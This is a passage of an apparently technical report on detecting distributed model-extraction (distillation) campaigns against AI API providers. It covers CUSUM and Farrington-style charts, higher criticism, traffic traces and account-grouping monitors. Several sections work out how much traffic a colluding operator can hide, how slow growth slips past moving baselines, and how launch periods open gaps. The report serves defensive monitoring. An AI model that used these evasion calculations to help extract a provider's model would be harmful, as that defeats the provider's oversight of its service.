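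Charting segments of traffic separately can make a small campaign much easier to detect. If all the relay's accounts belonged to a segment that normally sends a million requests a day, such as new accounts on one type of subscription, 30,000 extra requests would be 3 percent of that segment. With the same 2 percent variation, that is 1.5 standard deviations, as visible as the 3-million-request campaign is in the total. To keep the overall rate at one false alarm a year with 100 such segments, each chart needs an average run length of 100 years. This raises the delay only from 4.5 days to about 8.5, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the run length. If the relay's accounts were spread evenly over all 100 segments, the gain would disappear.

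### Cancelling shared movements

Shared variation also makes attacks on computer networks harder to detect, and one solution is to chart a quantity that it doesn't affect. In a SYN flood, an attacker ties up a server's memory by sending many requests to open a connection (SYN packets) and never completing them. Ordinary traffic also contains many SYN packets, and their number varies with the time of day. But ordinary connections also end, usually with a FIN packet and sometimes with an RST packet.

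Wang, Zhang and Shin's *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (2002) therefore compares the number of packets that open connections with the number that close them, and applies a CUSUM to the difference. If 1,000 connections normally open and 1,000 close in each period, a busy afternoon that doubles both numbers leaves the difference near zero, but a flood of 300 fake openings raises it by 300. The detector runs on the routers that connect local computers to the internet. It keeps a few running values instead of a record of each connection, so it needs very little memory and a flood can't easily overwhelm it. Wang and colleagues tested it in simulations that replayed recorded network traffic.

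The same team's later paper, *Change-Point Monitoring for the Detection of DoS Attacks*, uses a non-parametric CUSUM, which does not assume a particular distribution for the data, so that the detector would work at different sites with little adjustment. Such a chart lacks the exact optimality that Moustakides proved, because it does not use a specified likelihood ratio, but that is probably a good tradeoff for a provider with skewed usage data.

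*Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (Siris and Papagalou, 2004) compares a CUSUM with an adaptive threshold, which raises an alarm when traffic exceeds its recent average by a set percentage. It measures the probability of detection, the share of false alarms and the delay. The adaptive threshold performed well against intense attacks but worse against weaker ones, while the CUSUM remained reliable. *Review over Anomaly Detection algorithms for detecting SYN flooding attacks*, by Shaikh, Iqbal and Samad, also covers both algorithms.

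If the threshold is 50 percent above the recent average, an attack that adds 30 percent seldom crosses it. The attack also raises the recent average, and with it the threshold, so an alarm becomes less likely the longer the attack lasts. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline instead accumulates evidence of the attack in every period.

These experiments are encouraging about detecting small, lasting changes in a noisy count. They are weaker evidence about API abuse, because a flood has to be large to damage its target, while a distiller can send requests slowly over a longer period. API traffic also has no obvious equivalent of the balance between openings and closings, since a relay's requests receive replies like any others. The nearest substitute is probably a share, such as the proportion of requests that come from new accounts. A holiday should reduce both counts and leave the share roughly the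 same. If dividing by the total reduced the variation of the million-request segment from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the relay's 30,000 requests would be 6 standard deviations and would probably raise an alarm on the first day. A popular launch that brought in many new customers would also raise an alarm.

### Combining evidence from many accounts

Charting segments requires guessing where the colluding accounts are. Another approach gives each account its own statistic and combines them, in the hope that thousands of weak signals add up to a strong one. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) lists two such multistream schemes, one by Mei (2010) and one by Xie and Siegmund (2013).

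Mei's scheme runs a CUSUM on every account and raises an alarm when the sum of the CUSUM values is too high. These values can't be negative, so accounts with falling usage don't cancel out those with rising usage, whereas they would in a chart of total traffic. The accounts also don't have to change at the same time.

The sum still contains a little noise from every honest account, which is a serious problem when only a few accounts in a million are colluding. Xie and Siegmund reduce this noise by assuming that only a fraction p of the accounts has changed. An account whose data are R times more probable if it has changed than if it hasn't then contributes ln(1 − p + pR) instead of ln R, which shrinks weak evidence much more than strong evidence. With p at 0.005, an account with R = 20 adds 0.09 instead of 3.0, while one with R = 1,000 adds 1.8 instead of 6.9.

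Both schemes rely on independence between accounts. Suppose that a million accounts average 6 requests a day each, and that a campaign raises 5,380 of them by one standard deviation. The provider measures each account's deviation in standard deviations and adds them up. If the accounts are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 1,000 (the square root of a million), so the campaign raises it by 5.4 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. But suppose a shared influence also moves everyone's usage up or down by 2 percent. That is 0.12 requests per account, or about 0.049 standard deviations, which is too little to notice in any one account. Over a million accounts, it gives the sum a standard deviation of about 49,000, and the campaign then raises the sum by only 0.11 standard deviations.

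A provider can subtract each day's typical change in usage from every account's figures before combining them. This should remove most of the shared variation if customers respond to events in the same way, but they often don't. For example, a school holiday sharply reduces students' usage but hardly affects a bank's software.

Higher criticism, a method that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin analysed in 2004, tests for an excess of moderately unusual accounts instead of a high sum. Suppose 500 of a million accounts are colluding and each is 2.5 standard deviations above its usual level. About 233 honest accounts exceed a threshold of 3.5 standard deviations by chance, and that count has a standard deviation of about 15. About 79 colluding accounts also exceed the threshold, which raises the count by more than five times its standard deviation. The provider can be fairly sure that something is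 wrong, but three quarters of the accounts above the threshold are honest, and it can't tell them from the colluding ones.

The provider doesn't know in advance that 3.5 is a good place to count, so higher criticism tries every possible cut-off. It sorts the N accounts' p-values from smallest to largest, calculates

√N × (i/N − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

for the i-th smallest, and takes the largest result. In words, it compares the share of accounts below each p-value with the share expected by chance and measures the excess in standard deviations.

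The detection boundary is the mathematical limit on what any test of this kind can detect. If N^(1−β) of the N accounts are colluding, a larger β means fewer colluding accounts. For β between ½ and ¾, each colluding account must rise by at least √(2(β − ½) ln N) standard deviations for the campaign to be detectable. For β between ¾ and 1, (1 − √(1 − β))² replaces β − ½ in that formula. Below the boundary, every test does little better than guessing when N is very large. Above it, higher criticism works even when we don't know how many accounts are colluding or how strongly they have changed. When more than about √N accounts are colluding, which is 1,000 in a million, β is below ½ and a simple sum is enough.

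| Colluding accounts in a million | Rise needed in each, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 5.3 |

These values are optimistic because they describe what happens as the number of accounts grows without limit. If 500 out of a million accounts rose by 1.2 standard deviations, the excess would be less than one standard deviation at every cut-off, and a provider would not notice it.

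The p-values must also be very accurate. In the example with 500 accounts, the campaign raised the count from 233 to 312. If the provider's estimate of how often honest accounts exceed the cut-off were a quarter too low, it would see the same excess on a day without abuse. Skewed usage data makes errors of that size in the tail hard to avoid, and a product launch would cause far larger ones.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports the only test on AI traffic, and the results were poor. Khilar added campaigns of 50 colluding accounts to public chat logs and matched each account's volume to that of ordinary users, so that only the topics of its requests could reveal it. Higher criticism and the tests on single accounts detected the campaigns in at most 1 percent of weeks. They also exceeded the target false alarm rate of 1 percent, with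 false alarms in 7.5 percent of harmless weeks for higher criticism and 5.3 percent for the single-account tests. The experiment used scores for topic rather than volume, but it had the same independence problem, because ordinary users also turned to the same topics at the same time.

### How much excess can stay hidden

An operator who can wait may send a small excess for a long time. For a single account with a stable Poisson average, a small excess of e requests a day on a normal level of m carries about e²/(2m) of information per day. Setting T days' worth of information equal to ln γ shows how much the operator can send before a well-designed chart is likely to react:

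total hidden excess ≈ √(2mT ln γ)

This is a square-root law, which Khilar traces to research on hiding messages in pictures and radio signals, where the amount a sender can conceal grows only with the square root of the material around it. For the account that averages 6 requests a day, with one false alarm per 20,000 days, the hidden excess is about 60 requests in 30 days and about 120 in 120 days. Because the excess only doubles when the time quadruples, the average hidden rise falls from about 33 percent of normal usage to 17 percent.

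Khilar applies the law to the content of requests. In the chat logs, 1.48 percent of ordinary requests fell in the area of mathematics that a distiller would want. Over twelve weeks with 1,640 requests a week, ordinary users would send roughly 290 such requests, and the distiller could add only about 51 without becoming detectable. The same reasoning limits the number of accounts that can pose as a rare type of user. If 0.25 percent of 100,000 accounts are genuine users of that type, only about 14 colluding accounts could join them for twelve weeks undetected. Both limits depend on the provider knowing the normal share exactly and on that share staying constant. Khilar's own data are inconsistent with this, since ordinary users' behaviour was considerably more coordinated in one period of the logs than in another.

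For total traffic, the detection limit depends heavily on whether requests are independent. If they are, a provider that handles 100 million requests a day and accepts one false alarm a year could detect about 34,000 extra requests within a day, so even the relay would be near the limit. With 2 percent shared variation, the limit rises to about 6.9 million, and the number of extra requests a campaign can hide grows in direct proportion to the provider's traffic.

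The law is most useful for showing how much a provider gains by knowing which accounts belong together. Suppose an operator has taken over 1,000 accounts that each average 6 requests a day. If the provider monitors each account separately, the operator can hide about 60 extra requests in each over 30 days, or 60,000 in total. If the provider charts the accounts' combined requests instead, the operator can hide only about 1,900, as long as the accounts' ordinary usage is independent. No refinement of the single-account chart comes close to that improvement, but the provider has to identify the group first, which is rarely possible from request counts alone.

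## What happens to the limits when normal traffic keeps changing?

The delays calculated so far assume that the average and spread of normal traffic stay constant. In published traffic records, called traces, they rarely do for long. A trace lists the time and length of each request, and sometimes an anonymous customer number, but not the text. Most of the traces below come from platforms that host open-weight models. They are a good guide to the kinds of change a provider should expect, but a weaker guide to the size of those changes at a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

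### How model traffic moves

Normal traffic changes most regularly with people's working hours. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks of traffic on a platform for AI agents, where requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6 percent of their daytime level. Tasks that agents started themselves made up 35.8 percent of the total and arrived much more evenly around the clock. Many were automated jobs that ran at least every half hour.

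A worldwide customer base can hide the daily cycle in request volume. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found no pronounced daily cycle in the volume of 1.48 billion requests to a global model marketplace, but second-to-second fluctuations did follow one, peaking late at night. A limit that suits midday may therefore be too narrow at midnight, even if the average volume is the same.

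API traffic can also be irregular from day to day. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) recorded 213 days of requests to OpenAI's models through a regional service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Chat requests rose and fell with the working day and week, but API requests came in dense bursts with no clear cycle, and the burstiness varied sharply during the day.

More than 5 percent of chat requests to ChatGPT in that trace failed. Failures can inflate traffic because client software often retries automatically. If every failed request were retried until it succeeded, a failure rate of 5 percent would add about 5 percent to the number of requests, and a rate of 50 percent would double it, making an outage look like a surge in demand. Counting only successful requests, as Splunk's rule for cloud services does, avoids most of this problem.

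A few large customers can cause much of the change in total traffic. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service. For one model, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90 percent of the requests. The top customers' burstiness and request lengths were fairly stable, but their volumes rose and fell, which changed the characteristics of the combined traffic. The average prompt length for one of the models varied by a factor of 1.63 within a day.

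Because of this skew, a provider can easily improve detection by charting its largest customers individually and taking them out of the total. If they send 90 percent of requests, a campaign that makes up 0.5 percent of all traffic is about 5 percent of what remains. The gain would disappear if the campaign used one of the large accounts, but that account would have its own chart.

Over longer periods, the mix of models and uses changes too. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a trace of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users between April 2025 and April 2026. Daily volume peaked in late summer and autumn, then declined. The most popular models changed, and the median reply shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. An upper limit on reply length set from the first months' traffic would have been far too loose by the end.

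The same trace shows how hard it is to find a clean baseline. Many users of one popular model became active at about the same time in the middle of a month. Nixon and colleagues suggest that related accounts may have been splitting traffic to stay under the platform's limits. If so, a provider that used that month as its baseline would have built coordinated activity into its control limits.

### Growth and daily cycles

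Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Traffic may not grow as fast as capacity, but if a provider's traffic did, it would rise about 0.42 percent a day. With an upper limit fixed at 15 percent above the initial mean, average traffic would reach the limit after ln 1.15 / ln 4.6 = 0.092 years, or about 33 days. From then on, there would be false alarms on at least half of all days without abuse. If the limit were 6 percent above the initial mean, which is three standard deviations in the earlier examples of total traffic, average traffic would reach it in 14 days.

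The baseline is out of date on the first day because, at this rate of growth, the average of the past 60 days is about 12 percent below current traffic. The growth also inflates the measured standard deviation from 2 percent to about 7 percent. These errors partly cancel, so the limit starts about 8 percent above current traffic. The chart would be somewhat too insensitive at first and then, within three weeks, would raise false alarms on most days.

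Falling traffic is more dangerous because it doesn't trigger an alert at the upper limit. If ordinary traffic dropped by 20 percent, a campaign would have to add about 32 percent to the remaining traffic before the total reached a limit set 6 percent above the old mean. With a lower limit, the provider would at least learn that its baseline no longer applied.

A daily cycle also makes a chart insensitive. Suppose a provider receives 100 requests a second for twelve hours and 17.6 for the other twelve, the ratio that Zheng and colleagues measured. The mean is 58.8 and the standard deviation is 41.2, so the usual upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is about 182. Daytime traffic could rise by 80 percent, or night-time traffic tenfold, without triggering an alarm.

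### When neighbouring points resemble each other

Traffic in one hour tends to resemble traffic in the next, which statisticians call autocorrelation. This can make the limits much too narrow if the provider estimates the standard deviation from the differences between successive points, as Laney's correction does.

Suppose the points have a true standard deviation of σ and neighbouring points have a correlation of ρ. The difference between two neighbours then has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). If the points are independent, ρ is zero, and dividing the average absolute difference by 1.128 gives σ, as Laney intended. In general, the same calculation gives σ√(1 − ρ).

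With ρ = 0.5, the estimate is only 0.71σ, so limits set at three times the estimate lie 2.12 true standard deviations from the mean. If the points follow a bell curve, about 3.4 percent of them fall outside these limits, and the chart raises a false alarm about once in 29 points instead of once in 370. On an hourly chart, that is about four false alarms every five days instead of one every 15 days.

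Positive autocorrelation seems common in model traffic. Nixon and colleagues found that successive gaps between requests were positively correlated for many of the bursty models in their trace, so busy and quiet periods tend to persist. Zhang and colleagues report the mean squared difference between traffic in successive seconds. When traffic is otherwise stable, this equals 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance and ρ is the correlation between successive seconds. A provider can calculate the same quantity for its own traffic and compare it with twice the ordinary variance. If it is much smaller, limits based on successive differences will be too narrow.

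Estimating the standard deviation from all the baseline points would put the limits back at three true standard deviations. But if the baseline contains a trend or a daily cycle, the estimate includes that predictable movement as if it were random variation, which makes the limits too wide. The provider therefore has to remove the predictable movement before estimating the standard deviation.

### Charting forecast errors

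In 1988, the statisticians Layth Alwan and Harry Roberts proposed fitting a forecasting model to the data and charting the forecast errors, or residuals. If the model describes ordinary traffic well, its residuals are independent, and the usual limits work again. Alwan and Roberts recommended plotting the forecasts on a second chart so that people could still see the predictable movements.

In the simplest model, each deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous one plus a new random term. With ρ = 0.5, the forecast for the next hour is halfway between the current value and the mean. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.87σ, and a chart of them raises a false alarm once in 370 points, as intended.

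However, the forecast soon adapts to a campaign. Suppose a campaign raises traffic by 2σ and keeps it there. The first residual is too high by the full 2σ, which is 2.3 residual standard deviations. By the next hour, the forecast includes half of the increase, so each later residual is too high by only 1.2 standard deviations. A Shewhart chart of the residuals would take about 24 hours on average to raise an alarm, compared with about 6 if traffic were independent from hour to hour.

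A CUSUM of the residuals is faster, but autocorrelation limits how quickly any chart can detect a shift. Under this model, each point carries only (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) times as much information about a lasting shift as it would without autocorrelation. When ρ is 0.5, that is one third as much, so by Lorden's result the shortest possible delay is about three times as long. If a service's traffic is strongly autocorrelated, hourly data may reveal a slow campaign only slightly sooner than daily data.

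A seasonal regression can provide the forecast for traffic with a daily and weekly cycle. A provider might model the logarithm of hourly requests as the sum of a starting level, a steady trend, and a separate effect for each of the 168 hours of the week. It would then compare Monday at 9 a.m. with earlier Mondays at the same hour, after adjusting for growth. This assumes that the cycle keeps its shape and that public holidays have their own terms in the model.

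The growth of agents could break the first assumption. Suppose daytime traffic is 100 requests a second, night-time traffic is 17.6, and agents send 10 requests a second at all hours. If agent traffic doubles, daytime traffic rises by 10 percent but night-time traffic rises by 57 percent. A model with one growth rate for all hours would raise alarms every night. Separate charts for agents and people would help, if the provider could tell them apart.

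### The Farrington algorithm

Public health agencies have faced a similar problem for decades, because they have to detect outbreaks of many diseases from weekly counts that vary with the seasons, change over the years and include earlier outbreaks. In England and Wales, the agency responsible has used an algorithm by Paddy Farrington and colleagues since the early 1990s. The system monitors more than 3,300 kinds of organism each week, and epidemiologists investigate the ones it flags.

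*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) describes the original Farrington algorithm. For each disease, the algorithm uses counts from the current calendar week and the three weeks on either side of it in each of the past five years, which gives 35 counts from the same season. It then fits a regression with an expected count μ and a variance of φμ, where φ allows for overdispersion. The regression includes a trend only if the data show clear evidence of one.

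The algorithm then gives less weight to unusually high past counts and fits the regression again, so that old outbreaks do not raise the baseline. A past count that is three standardised units too high gets one ninth of the weight of an ordinary count. The alarm threshold is

U = μ × (1 + (2/3) × z × √(φμ + v) / μ)^(3/2),

where v is the variance of the estimate of μ. For a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, z is 2.58. The power of 3/2 allows for the skew of small counts.

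Finally, the algorithm calculates an exceedance score, (y − μ)/(U − μ), for the current count y. It flags a disease with a score of 1 or more if the past four weeks had at least five cases. For example, if μ is 20, φ is 2 and v is 4, the threshold is about 39. A week with 45 cases scores 1.3, and one with 35 scores 0.8. Epidemiologists receive the flagged diseases ranked by score.

The original version raised too many false alarms. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, blamed the small number of baseline weeks and the treatment of high counts. The original gave less weight to any count more than one standardised unit above expectation, which includes about one in six ordinary weeks, so it underestimated normal variation.

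The revision, published in full in 2013, uses every week of the past five years and models the seasons with ten levels. It always includes a trend and reduces the weight of a past count only when that count is more than 2.58 units too high. One version also calculates the threshold from a negative binomial distribution, a common model for overdispersed counts.

Enki and colleagues tested the original Farrington method and two revised versions on 20 years of real counts. To know where the outbreaks were, they separated apparent outbreaks from the background, moved them forward by a year and added them back. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) compared 21 methods on simulated counts in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*. The false-alarm rates below are per week for each disease or simulated series, and the target for the Farrington versions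 was 0.5 percent.

| Method | Test data | False-alarm rate | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Farrington | real counts | 1.63% | 57% |
| Revised Farrington, two versions | real counts | 0.76–0.87% | 51–53% |
| Original Farrington | simulated | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| Revised Farrington | simulated | 1.0% | 43.3% |
| CUSUM, four versions | simulated | 39.5–44.2% | 77.0–84.4% |

Across the 959 diseases in the test on real counts, the revision would cut false alarms from about 16 a week to 7 or 8. It also detected slightly fewer outbreaks, and the average delay in detecting outbreaks that lasted eleven weeks or more rose from 1.3 weeks to more than 2.4. The English agency still adopted the negative binomial version, which makes sense if its epidemiologists had more alarms than they could investigate.

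Even after the revision, the false-alarm rate was 1.5 to 2 times the target. A provider that bases its false-positive budget on a nominal rate should therefore measure the actual rate on harmless weeks before deciding how many analysts to hire. *Supervised learning improves disease outbreak detection* (2019) reports the same problem in Germany, where the revised algorithm still gives epidemiologists many false alarms to check.

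The CUSUM charts, which did so well in the previous section, did poorly here. Two of the four versions adjusted their expected counts with a regression, yet they still raised false alarms in at least 39.9 percent of harmless weeks. Bédubourg and Le Strat used default settings, so better tuning would probably help a lot. But because a CUSUM adds up small deviations, it also adds up small errors in the baseline. If the expected count is half a standard deviation too low every week, the chart cannot distinguish that error from a lasting outbreak.

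The Farrington algorithm avoids this problem by judging each week separately, as *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) notes, but this also means it doesn't accumulate evidence of a small, lasting rise. For total API traffic, a Farrington-type threshold seems the safer starting point. A provider could add a CUSUM of the residuals after checking that they average close to zero over several months without abuse.

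API providers rarely have five comparable years of data, but they can use hourly counts instead of weekly ones. Taking the same hour of the week, plus the hours just before and after it, from each of the past 12 weeks gives 36 counts, about as many as the original algorithm used. At 4.6-fold annual growth, traffic would rise by 42 percent over those 12 weeks, so the regression would have to include a trend.

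A method designed for weekly data may also need terms for individual days. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for Daily Syndromic Surveillance Aberration Detection* (Noufaly, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) used simulated daily health data with weekend and holiday effects to compare the revised Farrington algorithm with RAMMIE, a regression that models weekdays and public holidays directly. Among the methods with specificity above 90 percent, RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier, although Farrington had better sensitivity and specificity overall. Detecting abuse two days earlier would matter a great deal in a distillation campaign that lasts ten days.

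### Limits based on ranks

A rolling quantile is simpler than a regression. The provider sets a limit by rank, as Wilks did, but uses only recent data, such as the past eight weeks. The provider has to assume that the coming week will resemble the recent ones.

Steady growth in normal traffic makes it misleading to rank a new weekly total against earlier ones. Without growth, the new total would exceed all of the previous eight about 11 percent of the time. With growth of 3 percent a week and random variation of 2 percent, it would do so about 84 percent of the time. The provider therefore has to remove growth from the data before ranking the values.

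Conformal methods use ranks to guarantee a false-alarm rate. To calculate a p-value for a new value, they count the past values that are at least as large, add one, and divide by the total number of past values plus one. If the old and new values are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, a p-value of 1 percent or less occurs in at most 1 percent of harmless weeks, whatever the shape of the distribution.

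After fixed limits with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 percent raised alarms in 12 percent of later harmless weeks, Khilar tried rolling and conformal limits on chat logs. The rolling limits used the previous eight weeks, and the conformal limits used all earlier weeks. Before scoring each week, Khilar compared its requests with those of the preceding four weeks, which removed some of the slow drift.

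More history allows a stricter limit but makes exchangeability less plausible. With eight past weeks, the smallest possible p-value is one in nine. A p-value of 1 percent requires 99 past weeks, or almost two years, and the models and customers may have changed completely in that time. Daily data provides 99 values in about three months, but neighbouring days are less likely to be independent than neighbouring weeks.

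A conformal test martingale combines p-values over time, like a series of fair bets that something has changed. The provider starts with one unit of imaginary money and each week multiplies it by a number that is large when the p-value is small, such as 1/(2√p). With this formula, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and one of 0.64 reduces it by more than a third.

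If nothing has changed, the p-values are uniformly distributed (after random tie-breaking) and the average multiplier is 1, so the provider can't expect to make money. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that the probability of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 percent. This is a much stronger guarantee than an average run length, because an ordinary control chart will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Three weeks in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would bring the money to 125 units and raise an alarm.

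The lifetime guarantee can delay detection. In a typical harmless year, the money would shrink to about 0.00004 units. If a campaign then produced a p-value of 0.01 every week, the alarm would take ten weeks instead of three. The provider can avoid this delay by topping the money up to one unit whenever it falls below that, much as a CUSUM resets to zero. The provider then loses the lifetime guarantee, but the average wait for a false alarm is still at least 100 weeks.

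Both versions detect any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones. If traffic were stable for 20 weeks and then grew every week, a martingale started when the growth began would pass 100 units after six weeks. Conformal methods are therefore best used to set limits on the residuals of a good forecast. They remove the need to assume a bell curve, but the forecast still has to model ordinary changes in traffic.

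### The lag of a moving baseline

Many providers will probably prefer a baseline that updates itself. The usual choice is the running average from an EWMA chart, which gives the newest value a weight of w. If that value exceeds the baseline by d, the baseline rises by wd.

When traffic grows by g each period, the baseline falls further behind until the lag d reaches g/w, where w is the weight on the newest observation. The lag then stays constant because the baseline also rises by wd = g each period. A smaller w makes the baseline steadier but increases the lag, which brings ordinary traffic closer to the alarm limit.

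The table uses growth of 0.42 percent a day and an alarm limit 6 percent above the baseline. The last column shows the fastest steady rise at which average traffic would stay below the limit indefinitely.

| Weight of the newest day | Lag behind growth | Time to absorb half of a jump | Fastest rise without reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1 day | 3% a day |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 3 days | 1.2% a day |
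| 0.05 | 8.4% | 14 days | 0.3% a day |
| 0.02 | 21% | 34 days | 0.12% a day |

With a weight of 0.05, normal growth alone would push average traffic past the limit. The average would stay well below the limit with a weight of 0.2, but a campaign could then raise traffic by another 0.78 percent a day without reaching it, and would make up about a fifth of the total after a month. An operator might grow a campaign this slowly on purpose, but a relay that gradually attracted more customers would have the same effect without trying to hide.

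Adding a trend to the baseline keeps it from lagging behind steady growth, so the provider can give recent data less weight. But the trend also adapts to an abuse campaign that grows steadily. No setting can separate legitimate growth from abusive growth if both have the same shape, because the chart measures only their sum.

A gap between the baseline and the present solves the narrower problem of an outbreak raising its own baseline. Noufaly and colleagues describe two versions of the Early Aberration Reporting System, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used. One compares each count with the seven before it. The other leaves out the two most recent counts, which keeps the first two days of an outbreak out of the baseline. With an exponentially weighted baseline, a gap of G periods adds gG to the lag. At the growth rate above, a two-day gap adds less than 1 percent.

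A provider can also keep two baselines. A frequently updated one would help detect sudden changes, while a fixed one from several months earlier would show how much traffic had changed since then. Once a month, an analyst could break that change down by customer type, model and country. Growth that came mostly from verified businesses would be less worrying than the same growth from new accounts with no known owner. This review would be slow, but it could reveal changes that the frequently updated baseline had already incorporated.

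### Launches

A model launch is harder to handle than steady growth because legitimate and abusive traffic rise together. Legitimate customers try a new model on its first day, and a distiller has good reason to switch just as quickly, as MiniMax allegedly did, because the new model's outputs are more valuable.

A chart for a new model alone has no past traffic from which to set limits. The provider can chart the combined traffic of the old and new models, so that customers switching between them do not change the total. New customers and heavier use would still raise it. For example, if a launch were expected to increase total traffic by 40 percent, give or take 10 percentage points, a campaign that added 3 percent would be too small to detect in the total.

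Past launches are of little help in setting a limit. By Wilks's formula, a provider needs 29 comparable launches to be 95 percent confident that the largest traffic increase among them will be at least as large as 90 percent of future ones. At one launch every six weeks, collecting them would take more than three years. Limits for price cuts are no easier to set, since each cut changes demand by a different amount.

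The provider could instead suspend its volume alarms for a period after each model launch and keep those days out of the baseline. If it launched a model every six weeks and suspended the alarms for two weeks each time, they would be off for a third of the year. A ten-day operation like Zhipu's could fit within one of these periods.

Wider limits are therefore better than none, and the provider should check the launch period again once traffic has settled. An account that arrived on launch day and kept running at its maximum will be easier to spot a month later, when most curious newcomers have left or reduced their usage. The check may come too late to stop a distiller from collecting data, but it can still keep the campaign's traffic out of the next baseline.

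## Does comparing accounts catch what single-account charts miss?

A provider that charts colluding accounts together can detect much smaller campaigns than one that charts each account separately, but it first has to find those accounts. The topics and timing of requests sometimes show which accounts are colluding, and several studies from 2026 test how well a provider can identify them this way.

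Social networks faced this problem earlier. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that researchers at Duke University and Facebook built to find fake and stolen accounts. It groups accounts that do the same things at about the same times, because accounts under one operator's control tend to behave this way.

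Research on the copying of AI models started with single accounts. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measured the distances between a client's successive queries, because attackers' artificial queries were spaced differently from natural ones. It detected every earlier extraction attack with no false positives. The method doesn't carry over well to language models. When *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to text, the procedure flagged 51.6 percent of honest users and 49.0 percent of attackers, which is no better than chance.

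### Comparing a window of traffic with the baseline

Liu and colleagues' own test ignores accounts and asks whether the mix of requests has changed. A sentence encoder, which is a small language model, turns each request into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings lie close together. The test takes a window of 1,500 requests, from one account or many, and compares it with a baseline sample of the same size. The comparison uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

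MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the baseline sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both samples have the same mix of topics, requests in the window resemble the baseline about as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. Liu and colleagues set the limit from baseline data, as in ordinary process control, but used samples of text instead of measurements. They compared 1,000 pairs of baseline samples and took the value that 5 percent of the comparisons exceeded.

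The test raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of harmless windows, although the limit was set to allow 5 percent. The rate was lower because each new window's score was an average over 20 baseline samples, which varies less than the single comparisons used to set the limit. With one comparison per window, the false alarm rate was 5.3 percent.

The test caught every window in which attack requests made up a quarter or more of the traffic. It caught 93.7 percent of windows when the share was 10 percent, and 59.0 percent when it was 5 percent. These are averages over 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. In the two hardest combinations, it caught only 4 percent of windows with a 5 percent share.

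Larger windows make attacks much easier to detect. In theory, an attack share of s multiplies MMD² by s², while the random error is inversely proportional to the window size, so a window four times as large can reveal half the share. On five of the combinations, windows of 100 requests detected the 5 percent share 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.4 percent for windows of 1,500. By the same reasoning, detecting a share of 0.5 percent would take about 150,000 requests, which a provider with 100 million a day receives in about two minutes.

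That calculation assumes normal traffic doesn't change between the baseline and the window. Liu and colleagues drew their windows at random from a fixed pool, so normal traffic couldn't change. Each pool also held a single kind of text, such as film reviews or news articles, which makes an unusual topic easier to spot. When Khilar ran the test on real chat logs in time order, it raised false alarms in 11.6 percent of harmless weeks, against a target of 1 percent. It caught 60 percent of the campaigns that sent generated maths problems.

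The baseline also has to be free of attack requests. When Liu and colleagues used a baseline containing 5 percent attack requests, the test flagged 62.7 percent of harmless windows. It flagged only 0.3 percent of windows that also contained 5 percent attack requests, because those windows matched the baseline.

A provider can't tell from a window alarm which accounts are responsible. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a paper on manipulated ratings and engagement, suggests a way to identify them. The method first measures how distorted each total is, without looking at identities, and then adds that evidence to the record of every account that took part. An honest account may be present during one distorted period by chance, but is unlikely to be present during many.

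The method's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen colluding account above a randomly chosen honest one. The AUC rose from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.797 as the operator reused accounts more. The method would therefore be of little use against an operator who used each account only once.

### Searching for accounts that move together

Khilar's own monitor looks for the group directly. The study uses WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and treats each anonymised internet address as an account. Khilar replaced 50 honest accounts with colluding ones that together sent about 1,640 requests a week, or about 33 each, which is typical of an honest account. Khilar developed the monitor on 56 weeks of data, using the last 24 for testing, then froze its settings and ran it once on 17 later weeks.

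Khilar's monitor is still a control chart in most respects. It produces one number a week and compares it with a limit based on past weeks, with a target of false alarms in 1 percent of harmless weeks. But an ordinary chart follows a series chosen in advance, such as sign-ups or one account's requests, while Khilar's number describes the most suspicious group of accounts the monitor can find that week. The next week's group may have no members in common with it.

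The monitor first summarizes each account's topics by applying 300 mathematical functions to the embeddings of its requests. Each function turns a request into an arrow of length one whose direction depends on the topic. The monitor then adds up the account's arrows for each function. If an account's 33 requests are all about the same thing, the sum has a length of nearly 33, but if they are unrelated, the arrows mostly cancel and leave a length of about 6, the square root of 33.

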